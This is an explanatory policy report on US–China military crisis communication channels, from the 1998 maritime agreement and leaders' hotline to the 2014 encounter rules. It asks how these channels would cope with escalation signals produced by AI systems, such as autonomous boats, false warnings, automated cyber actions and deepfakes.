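# US–China military communication channels and signals produced by AI systems

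## What a crisis channel does and what an AI-generated signal is

Since 1998 the United States and China have set up telephone links, regular meetings and rules for encounters at sea and in the air, so that their armed forces can avoid incidents and talk when one happens. The officials who drafted these arrangements had people in mind, such as a pilot who flies too close or a captain who will not give way. Both armed forces are now building artificial intelligence into sensors, command systems and weapons. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes an American account according to which the two governments agreed in September 2026 to form "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (SI, or "super intelligence", is the White House's term for AI). As of early December 2026, no published military agreement between the two countries was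 known to cover what an AI system does on its own.

In a hypothetical case, an uncrewed US Navy boat patrolling the South China Sea at night loses the radio link to its operators. The software continues the patrol, as its designers intended, but some minutes later it turns the boat towards a Chinese frigate and holds that course. Nobody in the US Navy ordered the turn or yet knows about it. The frigate's captain has a few minutes to decide why the boat turned. Washington may have ordered a probe, the navigation software may have failed, or a third party may have hijacked the boat, and each would call for a different response. He cannot tell which from the boat's movement alone. His superiors could ask the Americans, but that would help only if a line exists, someone answers, and that person knows about the boat.

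### What the channels are for

A channel here means any standing arrangement by which two governments or militaries talk. In a crisis, one side uses it to ask what an act meant, and the other uses it to explain the act and, if the act is still going on, to promise to stop it. In 1967, according to the defence magazine The Watch, the United States used its hotline with Moscow to explain the purpose of fleet movements in the Mediterranean that the Soviet leadership might have taken as hostile. Direct, private talks allow more back-and-forth than public statements and put less pressure on either side to save face, as Horowitz and Scharre point out in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

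A promise to stop is useful only if the side that makes it can keep it. Horowitz and Scharre note that militaries want autonomy partly so that a craft can continue its mission without a link to its controllers, but nobody can recall a craft without a link. They compare this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought because they had not yet heard that their governments had signed a peace treaty.

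Channels take several forms, which serve different purposes. A telephone link can carry any subject at any hour, but only if one side decides to call and the other decides to answer. Regular consultations are far too slow for an incident in progress. Officers meet at set intervals, review what has happened since the last meeting and argue about who was at fault, and over the years they may learn how the other side interprets events. Swaine (2024), in a paper for the Quincy Institute, emphasizes this slower work most. He wants permanent and semi-permanent working groups of civilian and military officials, with agreed crisis manuals, and considers a simple hotline far short of what a crisis requires.

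A code of conduct sets rules in advance for how ships and aircraft should behave when they meet, so the two sides do not need to talk at the critical moment. A notification duty requires one side to tell the other about an exercise or a launch before it happens. Notification cannot fully cover autonomous machines, because a government can announce that it will deploy autonomous boats in an area but cannot give notice of a turn that nobody planned.

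One agreement can combine several of these forms. The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 regulated dangerous manoeuvres, gave the two navies ways to communicate about ship movements, and set up regular consultations. It is the usual model for US–China proposals. Tom Shugart, in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), concludes that the agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions but did not end them. Soviet warships were still shouldering American ships in the 1980s.

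These arrangements are confidence-building measures, which Lonergan describes as voluntary, non-binding steps that reduce opacity and help rivals communicate. They help when both governments want to avoid a conflict, but they do not stop a government that wants one. Shugart notes that a state can violate an agreement it finds inconvenient.

### Inadvertent escalation

Crisis channels are meant to prevent inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows because one side reads an act as more hostile than the other side meant it to be. Writers define the term differently. Shugart reserves "inadvertent" for a planned action with an unforeseen result, such as Germany's march through Belgium in 1914, which brought Britain into the war. He uses "accidental" when an unplanned incident triggers escalation, as in the second Gulf of Tonkin incident, when bad weather and spurious radar returns helped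 persuade American forces that North Vietnamese torpedo boats were attacking them. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of a workshop run by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, borrow a scheme made for AI. In that scheme, an accident is a malfunction, inadvertent escalation comes from leaders or operators using a system inappropriately, and unintentional conflict comes from uncertainty about how an algorithm will behave, which undermines a state's ability to signal.

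These distinctions are more useful to an investigator afterwards than to the captain of the frigate, who cannot tell a malfunction from a bad deployment decision while the boat is closing on him. The wider meaning, which applies whatever the cause of the misreading, is therefore better here.

### Four kinds of AI-generated signal

An AI-generated escalation signal is an act, warning or message that an AI system produces and that the other side could read as a sign of hostile intent. The term is this report's working term and appears in no treaty. The division into four kinds that follows is also this report's own.

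The movement of an uncrewed craft is the easiest kind of AI-generated signal to picture. Horowitz and Scharre observe that crossing into another state's territory can heighten tensions even if nobody fires, and that drones have been involved in escalatory incidents in the East and South China Seas. They also note that a craft can cause such an incident without malfunctioning. A human officer can work with an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" and will adapt it when the situation changes, but an autonomous system follows its programming even in situations its programmers never considered.

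A warning from a decision-support system (software that interprets data or recommends actions to commanders, who keep the decision) reaches the other side indirectly, through the military response to it. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) gives the example of a conflict-prediction system that issues a faulty warning of imminent attack. The rival sees bombers dispersing, submarines leaving port and missile crews going on alert, but not the warning that prompted these moves. From outside, a force reacting to a false alarm looks much like one preparing to strike.

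People have sometimes caught such errors. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov discounted a new satellite system's report that the United States had launched a nuclear strike. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation asks what he would have done with dozens of simultaneous high-confidence alerts from a modern system. But in 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the Aegis air-defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 civilians. According to Shoker and colleagues, the commander of a nearby American ship had correctly judged the aircraft to be civilian, but he trusted Aegis more than his own judgement and kept his view to himself.

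An autonomous cyber action can be defensive in purpose and still alarm the other side. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes cyber tools that "stumble into" sensitive parts of an adversary's strategic military networks during a crisis. Suppose a program tracing an intrusion follows it onto a server that also carries traffic for nuclear forces. The server's owner finds foreign code there and has to guess its purpose. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University worries that one side's automated defence could respond to suspicious activity, and that the other side could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, September 2026).

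The last kind of signal is the forged order or statement. In March 2022 a deepfake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, telling his soldiers to surrender. Shoker and colleagues expect worse, including fakes that can hold a live conversation and series of fakes, released over time between real events, that build up a false history. Unlike the other kinds, a forgery can come from a third party rather than either government. The two governments could use a crisis line to check whether a statement is real, but if synthetic audio can imitate a defence official, a voice on the line is no longer good evidence of who is calling.

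Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a product of the unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019, sorts AI-powered crises by their source. The first group is technical failures, caused by an error that engineers can identify, an error that they cannot, or a signal distorted by the natural environment. The second is government uses, intentional or accidental, that disrupt or destroy something. Sorting by source is the right scheme for prevention. The four kinds above are sorted by what the receiving side observes, because that side does not know the source.

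### Why a machine's act differs from a pilot's error

Governments have always had imperfect control over their forces, and rivals have always had to guess whether a reckless pilot was following orders. Horowitz and Scharre concede this more than once, which leaves the question of what AI changes.

The owner of an AI system may be as puzzled by its actions as the victim. After a collision, a navy can question the pilot, who will have some account of what he was doing, even if it is self-serving. With a machine-learning system, engineers may find a plain bug, or they may find nothing that explains the act, which is the unidentifiable error in Sisson's list. In the first hour, an honest official on the telephone may only be able to say that the cause is not yet known.

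An AI system's error can be repeated across a fleet, whereas one pilot's bad judgement affects only one aircraft. Boats that run the same software share its flaws, and if similar conditions trigger a flaw, many boats may act at once. To an observer that would look like coordination, which people generally take as evidence of an order. Systems on opposite sides can also trigger each other, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likens to the flash crashes that trading algorithms have caused in financial markets.

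The hardest problem is proving that a machine, rather than a person, chose an action, because the crew of another ship cannot inspect its software. According to Shugart, outsiders can observe an uncrewed craft's position, speed, markings, broadcasts and some of its weapons. He notes that they cannot readily verify whether it is under remote control or acting autonomously, what rules it follows for using force in an emergency or, in some cases, which state controls it. The question can remain open even after the event. A 2021 United Nations report described a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya as a lethal autonomous weapon, but specialists disputed the description.

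Some arithmetic shows why this matters, with numbers chosen only for illustration. Say that the Chinese side puts the chance of a deliberate American act at 20%. Washington calls to say that it was a software fault. An innocent government would say so 95% of the time, but a guilty one would say so 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule the probability of a deliberate act is now

(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 19%.

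The call moved the estimate by about one point. Now suppose that Washington also halts every boat of that type in the area, where the Chinese navy can watch them stop. Suppose too that an innocent government would do this 90% of the time and a guilty one 30%. Counting only the halt, the estimate drops from 20% to about 8%. A statement that a liar would also make carries little information, so a channel is more useful when it carries claims that the other side can check.

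A navy's claim that it lost control of an armed boat has some credibility because the admission is embarrassing. But a government that did order the boat's actions will be the most tempted to use this excuse. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* raises the possibility that states will feel freer to act aggressively if military decisions become harder to explain.

### Five tests for a channel

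Whether a given channel would help with such a signal depends on at least five things.

**Does the channel's text cover the event?** A leaders' telephone line covers any event, since leaders can talk about anything. Codes of conduct and notification duties apply only to the acts they list, so a rule about how ships pass each other does not apply to a forged broadcast. Shugart finds that some existing agreements mention uncrewed aircraft but would probably need updating for full autonomy.

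A crisis channel may need to connect within minutes. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, a government could have only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked, according to American and Chinese experts cited in The Straits Times. After a Chinese fighter and an American intelligence aircraft collided in 2001, China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer, according to an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks.

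The people on a crisis line seldom have both authority and technical knowledge. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* sorts China's military hotlines with various countries into four levels, from presidential down to battalion or brigade. Someone near the bottom may know what the boat did but lack the authority to say so. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. A minister with full authority still needs an engineer to tell him whether the fault is likely to recur in the next ten minutes.

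**Do the two sides share terms, and can they back up a claim?** Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks found they needed parallel American and Chinese glossaries to be sure of each other's meaning. Jiang's example is "meaningful human control", a phrase that both governments could use while permitting quite different degrees of autonomy. Each side also needs evidence for its claims. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant who replied to Sisson, wants crisis channels to include technical means of distinguishing a real system failure from a deliberate hostile act. He also proposes detailed logs of AI errors. He does not say how much of a log either military would let the other read, but it would probably not be much.

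Political disputes can keep a crisis channel from being used. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, declined a call from his American counterpart. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*, his ministry said he declined because the United States had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for dialogue. Observers disagree about why China refuses such calls. Shugart thinks Beijing treats military contact as a reward for better American behaviour, while one researcher quoted by Shoker and colleagues points to officials' fear of being blamed for a mistake. If Beijing withholds contact as a punishment, a faster line with better engineers on it will still go unanswered in an AI incident. If officers are afraid of blame, standing permission to report a machine fault, agreed before a crisis, might get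 the call answered sooner.

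## 1998 to 2013: the leaders' line, the maritime agreement and the defence telephone

The first crisis channels between Washington and Beijing grew out of a confrontation over Taiwan. In 1995 and 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near the island, and in March 1996 the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. The two governments had no dedicated line for asking about each other's intentions. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports that talks on a telephone link between the presidents began after this confrontation. Military relations then warmed for a while, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* describes the contacts of 1997 and 1998 as close. In the first four months of 1998 the two sides concluded agreements on maritime matters and the presidential line.

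### The maritime agreement

The US defence secretary, William Cohen, and China's defence minister, General Chi Haotian, signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) in Beijing on 19 January 1998, and it took effect the same day. The official text, in the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998), has nine short articles. In it, the two defence ministries undertake to "encourage and facilitate, as appropriate" consultations about what their maritime and air forces do at sea. Most of the other articles concern how those consultations run.

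The main event is an annual meeting of two or three days, which the two countries take turns hosting. An admiral or general leads each delegation, which also includes officers who work at sea and civilian officials. Working groups of specialists study subjects assigned at the annual meeting and report back to it. Either side can also propose a special meeting on a particular concern, through its defence attaché or another diplomatic channel, but the other side must agree.

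The two sides must also agree on the agenda. The suggested subjects are search and rescue, communication between ships that meet, the interpretation of the navigation rules and the avoidance of accidents, "among other items". Delegates could therefore discuss uncrewed boats, which are part of a navy's activities at sea, but would find it harder to fit in a false missile warning or a forged order. The talks are confidential, and outsiders see at most an agreed summary. This lets officers speak more frankly but makes it hard for others to judge what the talks have achieved.

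The maritime agreement sets no limit on how close ships and aircraft may come to each other. It establishes no signals or telephone line, sets no deadline for special meetings and does not oblige either side to explain an incident. A ministry that cannot attend a meeting need only say so in writing, and either ministry can leave the agreement on three months' notice.

Even the annual meeting was not held every year. The April 2002 meeting was only the third, more than four years after the signing, according to a statement that the U.S. State Department (2002) distributed. However, the two militaries were still meeting under the agreement in 2026.

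The drafters also left the main dispute unresolved. The text refers to forces "operating in accordance with international law", but the two governments disagree about what that law allows. The United States holds that its ships and aircraft may gather intelligence anywhere outside another country's 12-mile territorial sea. China claims a right to restrict such activity in its exclusive economic zone, which extends 200 nautical miles from its coast. A rule on how an interceptor should approach a surveillance aircraft would have implied that the surveillance aircraft had a right to be there. Freeman and McFarland report that, according to experts, Beijing sees codes of conduct as legitimising American operations near China.

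### The comparison with the 1972 agreement

The American and Soviet navies had started with rules for conduct at sea. After several collisions and close passes in the 1960s, the United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. Its provisions, as summarised by the Federation of American Scientists, differ from those of the 1998 US–China agreement on nearly every point except the yearly meeting.

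| | US–Soviet agreement, 1972 | US–China agreement, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed | The US Navy secretary and the head of the Soviet Navy | The two defence ministers |
| Conduct | No simulated attacks, no launching objects towards ships, no lighting up a ship's bridge; surveillance ships keep a safe distance | No rules |
| Signals between ships | Accepted international signals, with an extra code from 1974 | A suggested subject for discussion |
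| Advance notice | Usually three to five days for anything dangerous to ships or aircraft | None |
| After an incident | Information passes through naval attachés | A special meeting, if both sides agree |
| Review | Annual meeting | Annual meeting |

The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to American commanders, sets out how the system works with Russia, which inherited the Soviet obligations. An American captain near a Russian ship signals his intended manoeuvres with flags, or at night with a flashing light backed up by radio. The radio call uses a set channel and plain call signs such as "U.S. WARSHIP".

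If a US captain thinks a Russian ship has broken the rules, he promptly reports both vessels' positions, courses and speeds, and the signals they exchanged. The Navy can then raise the matter with the Russian naval attaché soon after the incident. A detailed report follows within 15 working days, with a chronology, a chart and, if possible, video, which the instruction calls "by far the most convincing evidence of a violation". Officers from both navies argue over these reports at the annual review. The instruction keeps these exchanges separate from diplomatic protests, so the two navies can dispute a manoeuvre without either government formally accusing the other.

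The 1998 agreement provides for an annual review but sets no rules by which officers could judge each other's conduct. An American admiral could complain that a Chinese fighter had come too close, and his counterpart could reply that the American aircraft should not have been there.

It is unclear how much the 1972 rules achieved. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, but he was speaking of his own service's agreement, and relations between the superpowers had also changed in other ways. The rules were also deliberately vague. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, and gave way only on the understanding that they could raise the issue again. The Americans preferred general standards, such as requiring aircraft commanders to use "the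 greatest caution and prudence" when approaching the other side. Pilots can interpret that phrase, but a distance in metres would be much easier to build into the software of an uncrewed boat.

### The presidents' line

The leaders' telephone line came three months after the maritime agreement. Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin had announced the plan at a summit in Washington in 1997, where Clinton said it would let them confer "at a moment's notice" (Los Angeles Times, *Hotline Between China, U.S. Runs Cold in Crisis*, 1999). Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith (1998), in *Executive Agreements Database*, list the agreement as "Direct Secure Telephone Link" and give 29 April 1998 as the date of both signature and entry into force. The US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, and the Chinese foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, announced that the line would help the leaders talk "rapidly, directly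 and candidly", but did not specify how quickly a leader had to come to the telephone.

The line carried voice. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements*, the American–Soviet hotline instead carried text, first by teletype and from 1986 also by fax, which let the leaders send each other maps and charts. A written message can arrive while the recipient is asleep or undecided, and his staff can translate and discuss it before he replies. A voice call requires both leaders to be available at the same time and ready to say something.

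The presidents did use the line in ordinary times. In May 2000, Jiang called Clinton on it to thank him for getting a trade bill through the House of Representatives (Wilkison, *Jiang-Clinton*, Voice of America, 2000).

### Belgrade, 1999

The first crisis came about a year after the signing. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. NATO had meant to hit a Yugoslav munitions warehouse but was using out-of-date maps, according to HuffPost's *Dealing with a PR Disaster*, which draws on an interview with an American diplomat. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists and injured more than 20 others.

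Albright went to the Chinese embassy in Washington on the Saturday night to apologise, according to an official US account published by the USC US-China Institute. Clinton wanted to tell Jiang personally that weekend that the bombing was a mistake, but could not reach him by telephone. When reporters asked whether Jiang was snubbing the president, the White House spokesman, Joe Lockhart, replied that Clinton had sent a diplomatic message offering to talk when Jiang was ready.

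On Thursday 13 May the Chinese ambassador, Li Zhaoxing, came to the White House to say that Jiang would talk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Calls Kosovo Crisis ‘Crucial Test’*. The two presidents spoke on the night of 14 May, according to *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. This was five or six days after Clinton first tried to reach Jiang and about a week after the bombing. Some later writers mention only the unanswered calls. Karson and Koh, for example, say in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the hotline in 1999 "went unanswered", which is true of the first weekend but not of the whole week.

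A faster connection might have calmed things a little, but Clinton did not yet have much to tell Jiang. He could say that the bombing was an accident and that he was sorry, but not how it had happened. In the call on 14 May, according to the Chinese account, he promised an investigation. His envoy Thomas Pickering delivered the results in Beijing on 17 June, 41 days after the bombing. The explanation in *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (Pickering, 1999) is based on material that the US intelligence agencies and the Defense Department had compiled.

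By then many people in China had decided that the United States had bombed the embassy on purpose, and Chinese officials and newspapers insisted on this despite the apologies. The apologies could not settle the matter, because a government that had bombed the embassy deliberately would have apologised too.

### The EP-3 collision, 2001

On Sunday 1 April 2001, a US Navy EP-3 intelligence aircraft and a Chinese J-8 fighter collided over the South China Sea, killing the Chinese pilot. The damaged EP-3 landed on the Chinese island of Hainan, and China held the crew for 11 days.

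In the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2001), the Pentagon's spokesman said that Chinese fighters had flown too close to American aircraft several times in the months before the collision and that the United States had complained to China about it. The United States had therefore been able to complain through existing contacts, but the interceptions had continued. A reporter at the briefing asked whether the maritime agreement provided for a joint investigation, but its text has no such provision.

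The US ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral and naval aviator who had led all American forces in the Pacific. He asked for a meeting at the foreign ministry as soon as he heard of the collision, but it was a Sunday morning and he found nobody there. This account comes from an American diplomat's recollections in *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), from ADST, which collects oral histories from US diplomats.

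Accounts of how long he waited differ:

- The Jamestown Foundation's *U.S.-China Military Hotline a Model for Cross-Strait CBM*, citing congressional researchers, reports Prueher's complaint that the foreign ministry and the Chinese military did not respond for "several hours".
- The American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, puts the wait for a meeting with foreign ministry officials at 12 hours. Freeman and McFarland give the same figure for the ministry's delay in answering his call.
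- Pacific Forum (2022), a research institute in Honolulu, says that China answered no calls for 24 hours. It quotes John Keefe, who worked at the embassy, calling it "the day of phone calls not returned".

Twelve hours is the best figure for the foreign ministry, because two accounts give it and one ties it to a definite event, the ambassador's first meeting. "Several hours" is a vaguer version of roughly the same figure. If Prueher was meeting diplomats after 12 hours, the 24-hour figure cannot be right for every Chinese office, although it may be right for the Chinese military. Keefe's remark is consistent with either figure.

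Karson and Koh write that calls on the presidential hotline also went unanswered in 2001, but according to Pacific Forum nobody used it. Either way, the recorded delays were in the embassy's ordinary calls, not on the hotline.

The silence may have had more than one cause. The diplomat in ADST's account says the embassy learned a good deal about how the Chinese system "worked — or didn't work", especially between Beijing and Hainan. Officials in the capital may themselves have been waiting for the facts. Washington also had trouble establishing them, because the people who knew best what had happened in the air were in Chinese custody.

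Once talks began, their pace depended largely on Chinese domestic politics. Jiang attended a large ceremony in Beijing that honoured the dead pilot as a martyr, and the White House had to wait for the mourning to end. One American participant says in The Wire China's *Eleven Days, Part II* that White House staff pressed him on how long it would last, and he could only guess about a week. The crew went home after the ambassador delivered the "letter of two sorries", in which the United States said it was very sorry for the pilot's death and for landing without clearance.

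### The Defense Telephone Link

After the collision, American officials wanted a faster line between the two militaries. One told DefenceTalk that the ordinary channels could not be activated "on five minutes notice" in a crisis or at a weekend. The American Foreign Policy Council thinks this was the wrong lesson. A direct line had existed since 1998, and in the council's view the problem was that China did not answer. Events mostly support this view, although a line to the defence ministry did give the Pentagon a specific office to call.

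The two countries took about five years to agree on the line. The United States first suggested it in 2003, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Patterson's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries* reported that President George W. Bush pressed Jiang's successor, Hu Jintao, on it in September 2007. That November the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, announced in Beijing that the two sides had agreed to go ahead.

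David Sedney, a deputy assistant secretary of defence, and Major General Qian Lihua, head of the Chinese defence ministry's foreign affairs office, signed the agreement in Shanghai on 29 February 2008, according to Defense News' *China, U.S. To Create Hot Line* (2009). The Chinese ministry gave no details at the time, but officials told Xinhua that the line would provide "instant contact" between defence and military leaders, especially in emergencies, as China Daily's *China, US agree on military hotline* (2008) reported. The U.S. State Department later published the eight-page text in the US treaty series as *Defense telephone link* (2012).

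Gates made the first call in April 2008, to the new Chinese defence minister, General Liang Guanglie. The call was partly a test, and Gates congratulated Liang on his promotion (Baker, 2008, *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China*).

The Defense Telephone Link (DTL) is not a red telephone on a minister's desk. One capital sends the other a request, and if the other accepts, senior officials speak over encrypted lines, by voice or, since 2015, also by video. The most detailed published procedure is an annex on crisis calls that the two ministries added in 2015 to their memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities. The USC US-China Institute has published the text. A call goes through these steps:

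1. The side that wants to talk sends a written proposal. It gives the name and title of the caller and of the person it wants to reach, the reason for the call, a time and an alternative time, and whether the call will be voice, video or on a non-secure line.
2. The other side should reply in writing within 24 hours, with a yes or a no. If the person is unavailable in a crisis, it may offer someone else.
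3. If the two sides cannot agree on a time, either may propose a more junior official.
4. The call should preferably take place within 48 hours of the first proposal. If the link is down, the two sides should consider ordinary, non-secure communications.

Any official or officer whom both sides accept can use the link, not only the two ministers. A proposal does not have to specify language or interpreters, so the two staffs have to arrange these themselves. The whole procedure is voluntary, and nearly every verb in it is "should" or "may".

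### Where the 48 hours come from

Many accounts of the DTL mention a waiting period. Karson and Koh state that it "requires 48 hours' advance notice to set up a call", and give this as one reason the line would be too slow for an AI incident. *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline during the spy balloon* (2023), an Associated Press report in Fortune, instead describes the period as 48 hours or more in which the other side may respond, and adds that nothing in the pact stops top officials from talking at once.

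Under the annex, the side proposing a call should give 48 hours' notice, "consistent with the consensus reached in the 2008 Agreement", but during a crisis "a call may be requested without advance notice". Forty-eight hours is also the preferred time for completing a call, which may be why some writers treat it as the period for replying, which is 24 hours.

The 48-hour notice rule applies to routine calls but not in a crisis. This exception covers only the request, and the other side still has 24 hours to reply. China could receive an urgent proposal, wait 23 hours, decline in writing and still have followed the procedure. In an incident with an uncrewed boat, where a captain has minutes to decide, the reply period would matter far more than the notice rule that most critics mention.

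Neither number seems to have mattered much in the line's early years. Sedney, who had negotiated the line, told the Associated Press that Chinese staff answered when Americans called to test it or send holiday greetings. On anything more sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders and call back, and then "nothing would happen".

In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea and demanded that it leave. Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the head of the US Navy, recalled that when the Americans tried to call, "it just rang". Officials from the two militaries spoke about 24 hours later. In later crises Beijing sometimes refused calls outright.

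### A commander who can explain

These instruments presuppose that somebody on each side knows what its forces did and why. Under the annex on crisis calls, the side requesting a call is asked to state the reason, and the listed aims include a better understanding of "each side's intent". A captain following the 1972 rules signals the manoeuvre he intends to make and afterwards writes up what he did. The delegations under the maritime agreement include officers who work at sea, because they can say what an encounter was like.

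The assumption was shaky even when people made all the decisions. In the Belgrade case, the United States had the aircrews, the planners, the maps and a strong reason to clear itself, but it still took 41 days to give China a full explanation. After the EP-3 collision, the Chinese pilot was dead and the American crew was in detention. Both governments at least knew that an explanation existed and who could give it.

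An autonomous boat's records may give its position, course and speed for every second of the encounter, which is better evidence than most captains could produce under the 1972 rules. But the records may not show why the boat turned. In that case, an American official filling in the request for a call could describe the turn accurately but would have nothing to write about intent.

Under the published texts, he could still call to say that the Navy did not order the turn, does not yet know the cause and has told its other boats to stop. The texts do not require the call, though, and making it would mean admitting to a rival that he did not understand his own equipment. He might prefer to wait for the engineers.

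## 2014 to 2020: rules for encounters, notice of major activities and staff talks

The maritime agreement and the DTL gave officials ways to talk, but a captain or pilot who met the other side at close range had only the ordinary traffic rules to follow. In December 2013 a Chinese naval ship cut in front of the USS Cowpens, an American cruiser watching China's first aircraft carrier in the South China Sea, and the cruiser had to manoeuvre to avoid a collision. In August 2014, by the Pentagon's account, a Chinese fighter flew within about ten metres of a US Navy patrol aircraft near Hainan and rolled over the top of it.

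Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping discussed common rules in June 2013, and three documents followed in 2014. In April, Pacific navies adopted a Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES). In November, the American and Chinese defence ministries signed the Rules of Behavior memorandum, which covers how military ships and aircraft act when they meet, and the Notification memorandum, which covers notice of major military activities. None of the three documents is legally binding.

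### The encounter code

*Avoiding Incidents at Sea* (Zhou, 2014) reports that New Zealand first proposed a code for unplanned encounters at sea (CUES) in 1994. In 2014, 21 member states of the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a forum of navies, voted unanimously for a new edition in Qingdao, China. Each navy decides for itself whether to adopt the code, and the symposium does not judge disputes about it. A private blogger has posted the English text beside a Japanese translation as *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* (2019), and warns that the copy may contain typing errors.

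A captain should keep a safe distance from foreign ships, but the code sets no minimum. He should judge the distance from the visibility, the traffic, the weather, the handling of both ships, the reliability of his engines, the training of his crew and, finally, his understanding of what the other crew intends to do. A captain who cannot tell what the other ship will do therefore has a reason to leave more room.

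For signals, the code relies mostly on the flags, lights and sounds of the 1972 collision regulations (COLREGS), the traffic rules for ships everywhere. It adds steps for a breakdown, such as a steering failure. The disabled ship should sound at least six short whistle blasts and hoist two black balls by day or show two red lights, one above the other, at night. If it is turning, it should indicate which way. Other ships should keep clear.

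Radio is the preferred means of contact. Ships call each other on VHF channel 16, in English unless they agree on another language, and then move to a working channel. A captain who does not know a ship's call sign addresses it as "unknown station" and gives its position, course and speed so that its crew knows the call is for them. The crew should then answer. The two captains may also tell each other their positions and what they plan to do next, but the code does not require them to.

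A prudent commander also avoids acts that the other side could misread. He does not aim guns, missiles, torpedo tubes or fire-control radar at a ship or aircraft he meets. He does not fire rockets towards it, shine lights on its bridge or cockpit, use lasers that could harm people or equipment, or let his aircraft stage mock attacks nearby.

The code's main weakness in Asian waters is its scope. It applies only to naval ships and aircraft, while *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations* finds that most incidents in the East and South China Seas involve civilian law enforcement vessels and aircraft. The article also describes the code's geographical reach as unclear. In addition, the code applies only when ships meet "casually or unexpectedly". If a destroyer is ordered to shadow a particular foreign ship, the encounter is arguably planned, although the destroyer's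 captain would have no good reason to ignore the code's safety advice.

### The Rules of Behavior memorandum

The bilateral memorandum is built largely from older rules. The preamble to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) cites the law of the sea, COLREGS, the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, the 1998 maritime agreement and CUES. According to The National Interest's *MOUs*, the memorandum creates no new rules. A captain who follows CUES on distance, signals and radio should therefore already satisfy it.

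The memorandum adds a promise between the United States and China, and its geographical scope is clear. Dutton and Erickson (2015) point out in *When Eagle Meets Dragon* that it applies everywhere on, under and above the ocean. They note that at the time American and Chinese units met most often in the Gulf of Aden, off Yemen and Somalia, rather than in the disputed seas near China. Like CUES, the memorandum concerns navies and air forces, and its preamble refers to "naval vessels and military aircraft". It does not cover China's coast guard or fishing militia.

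The 2014 text initially covered ships. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2015) records that a supplement, signed on 15 and 18 September 2015, added an annex on air encounters. China Daily's *China, US seal deals on defense* (2015) lists the annex's subjects as safe flying, basic communication, the announcement of danger zones and coordination at the scene of an emergency. According to Marine Link, the annex also covers radio frequencies for distress calls. Newspapers focused on the clause saying that aircrew should refrain from "uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures", as quoted in The Himalayan Times' *China, US stress good manners in avoiding aerial incidents*.

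Nobody enforces these rules. Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Marine Link that an aggressive pilot or captain could simply disregard them and cause an accident. In October 2015, however, NDTV reported that American military officials thought the new protocols had helped prevent another incident as severe as those of 2013 and 2014. Their view rested on only about a year of evidence, and they had wanted the rules. The two militaries have kept using the memorandum as a standard, and in November 2026 they again reviewed its implementation at a meeting under the maritime agreement, according to Global Times (2026).

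### Uncrewed craft under the rules

CUES defines naval aircraft to include any "unmanned aerial system or vehicles", alongside helicopters and fixed-wing aircraft. It has no equivalent phrase for uncrewed craft on or under the water. It defines a naval ship as a warship, a naval auxiliary or a submarine, so it covers an uncrewed boat only if the boat counts as one of these.

It fits "warship" badly. CUES leaves that term to general international law, where the usual definition has four parts. The San Remo Manual, a restatement of the law of naval warfare that the ICRC publishes, defines a warship as a ship that

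- belongs to a state's armed forces,
- bears the external marks of its nationality and character,
- is under the command of a commissioned officer, and
- has a crew under military discipline.

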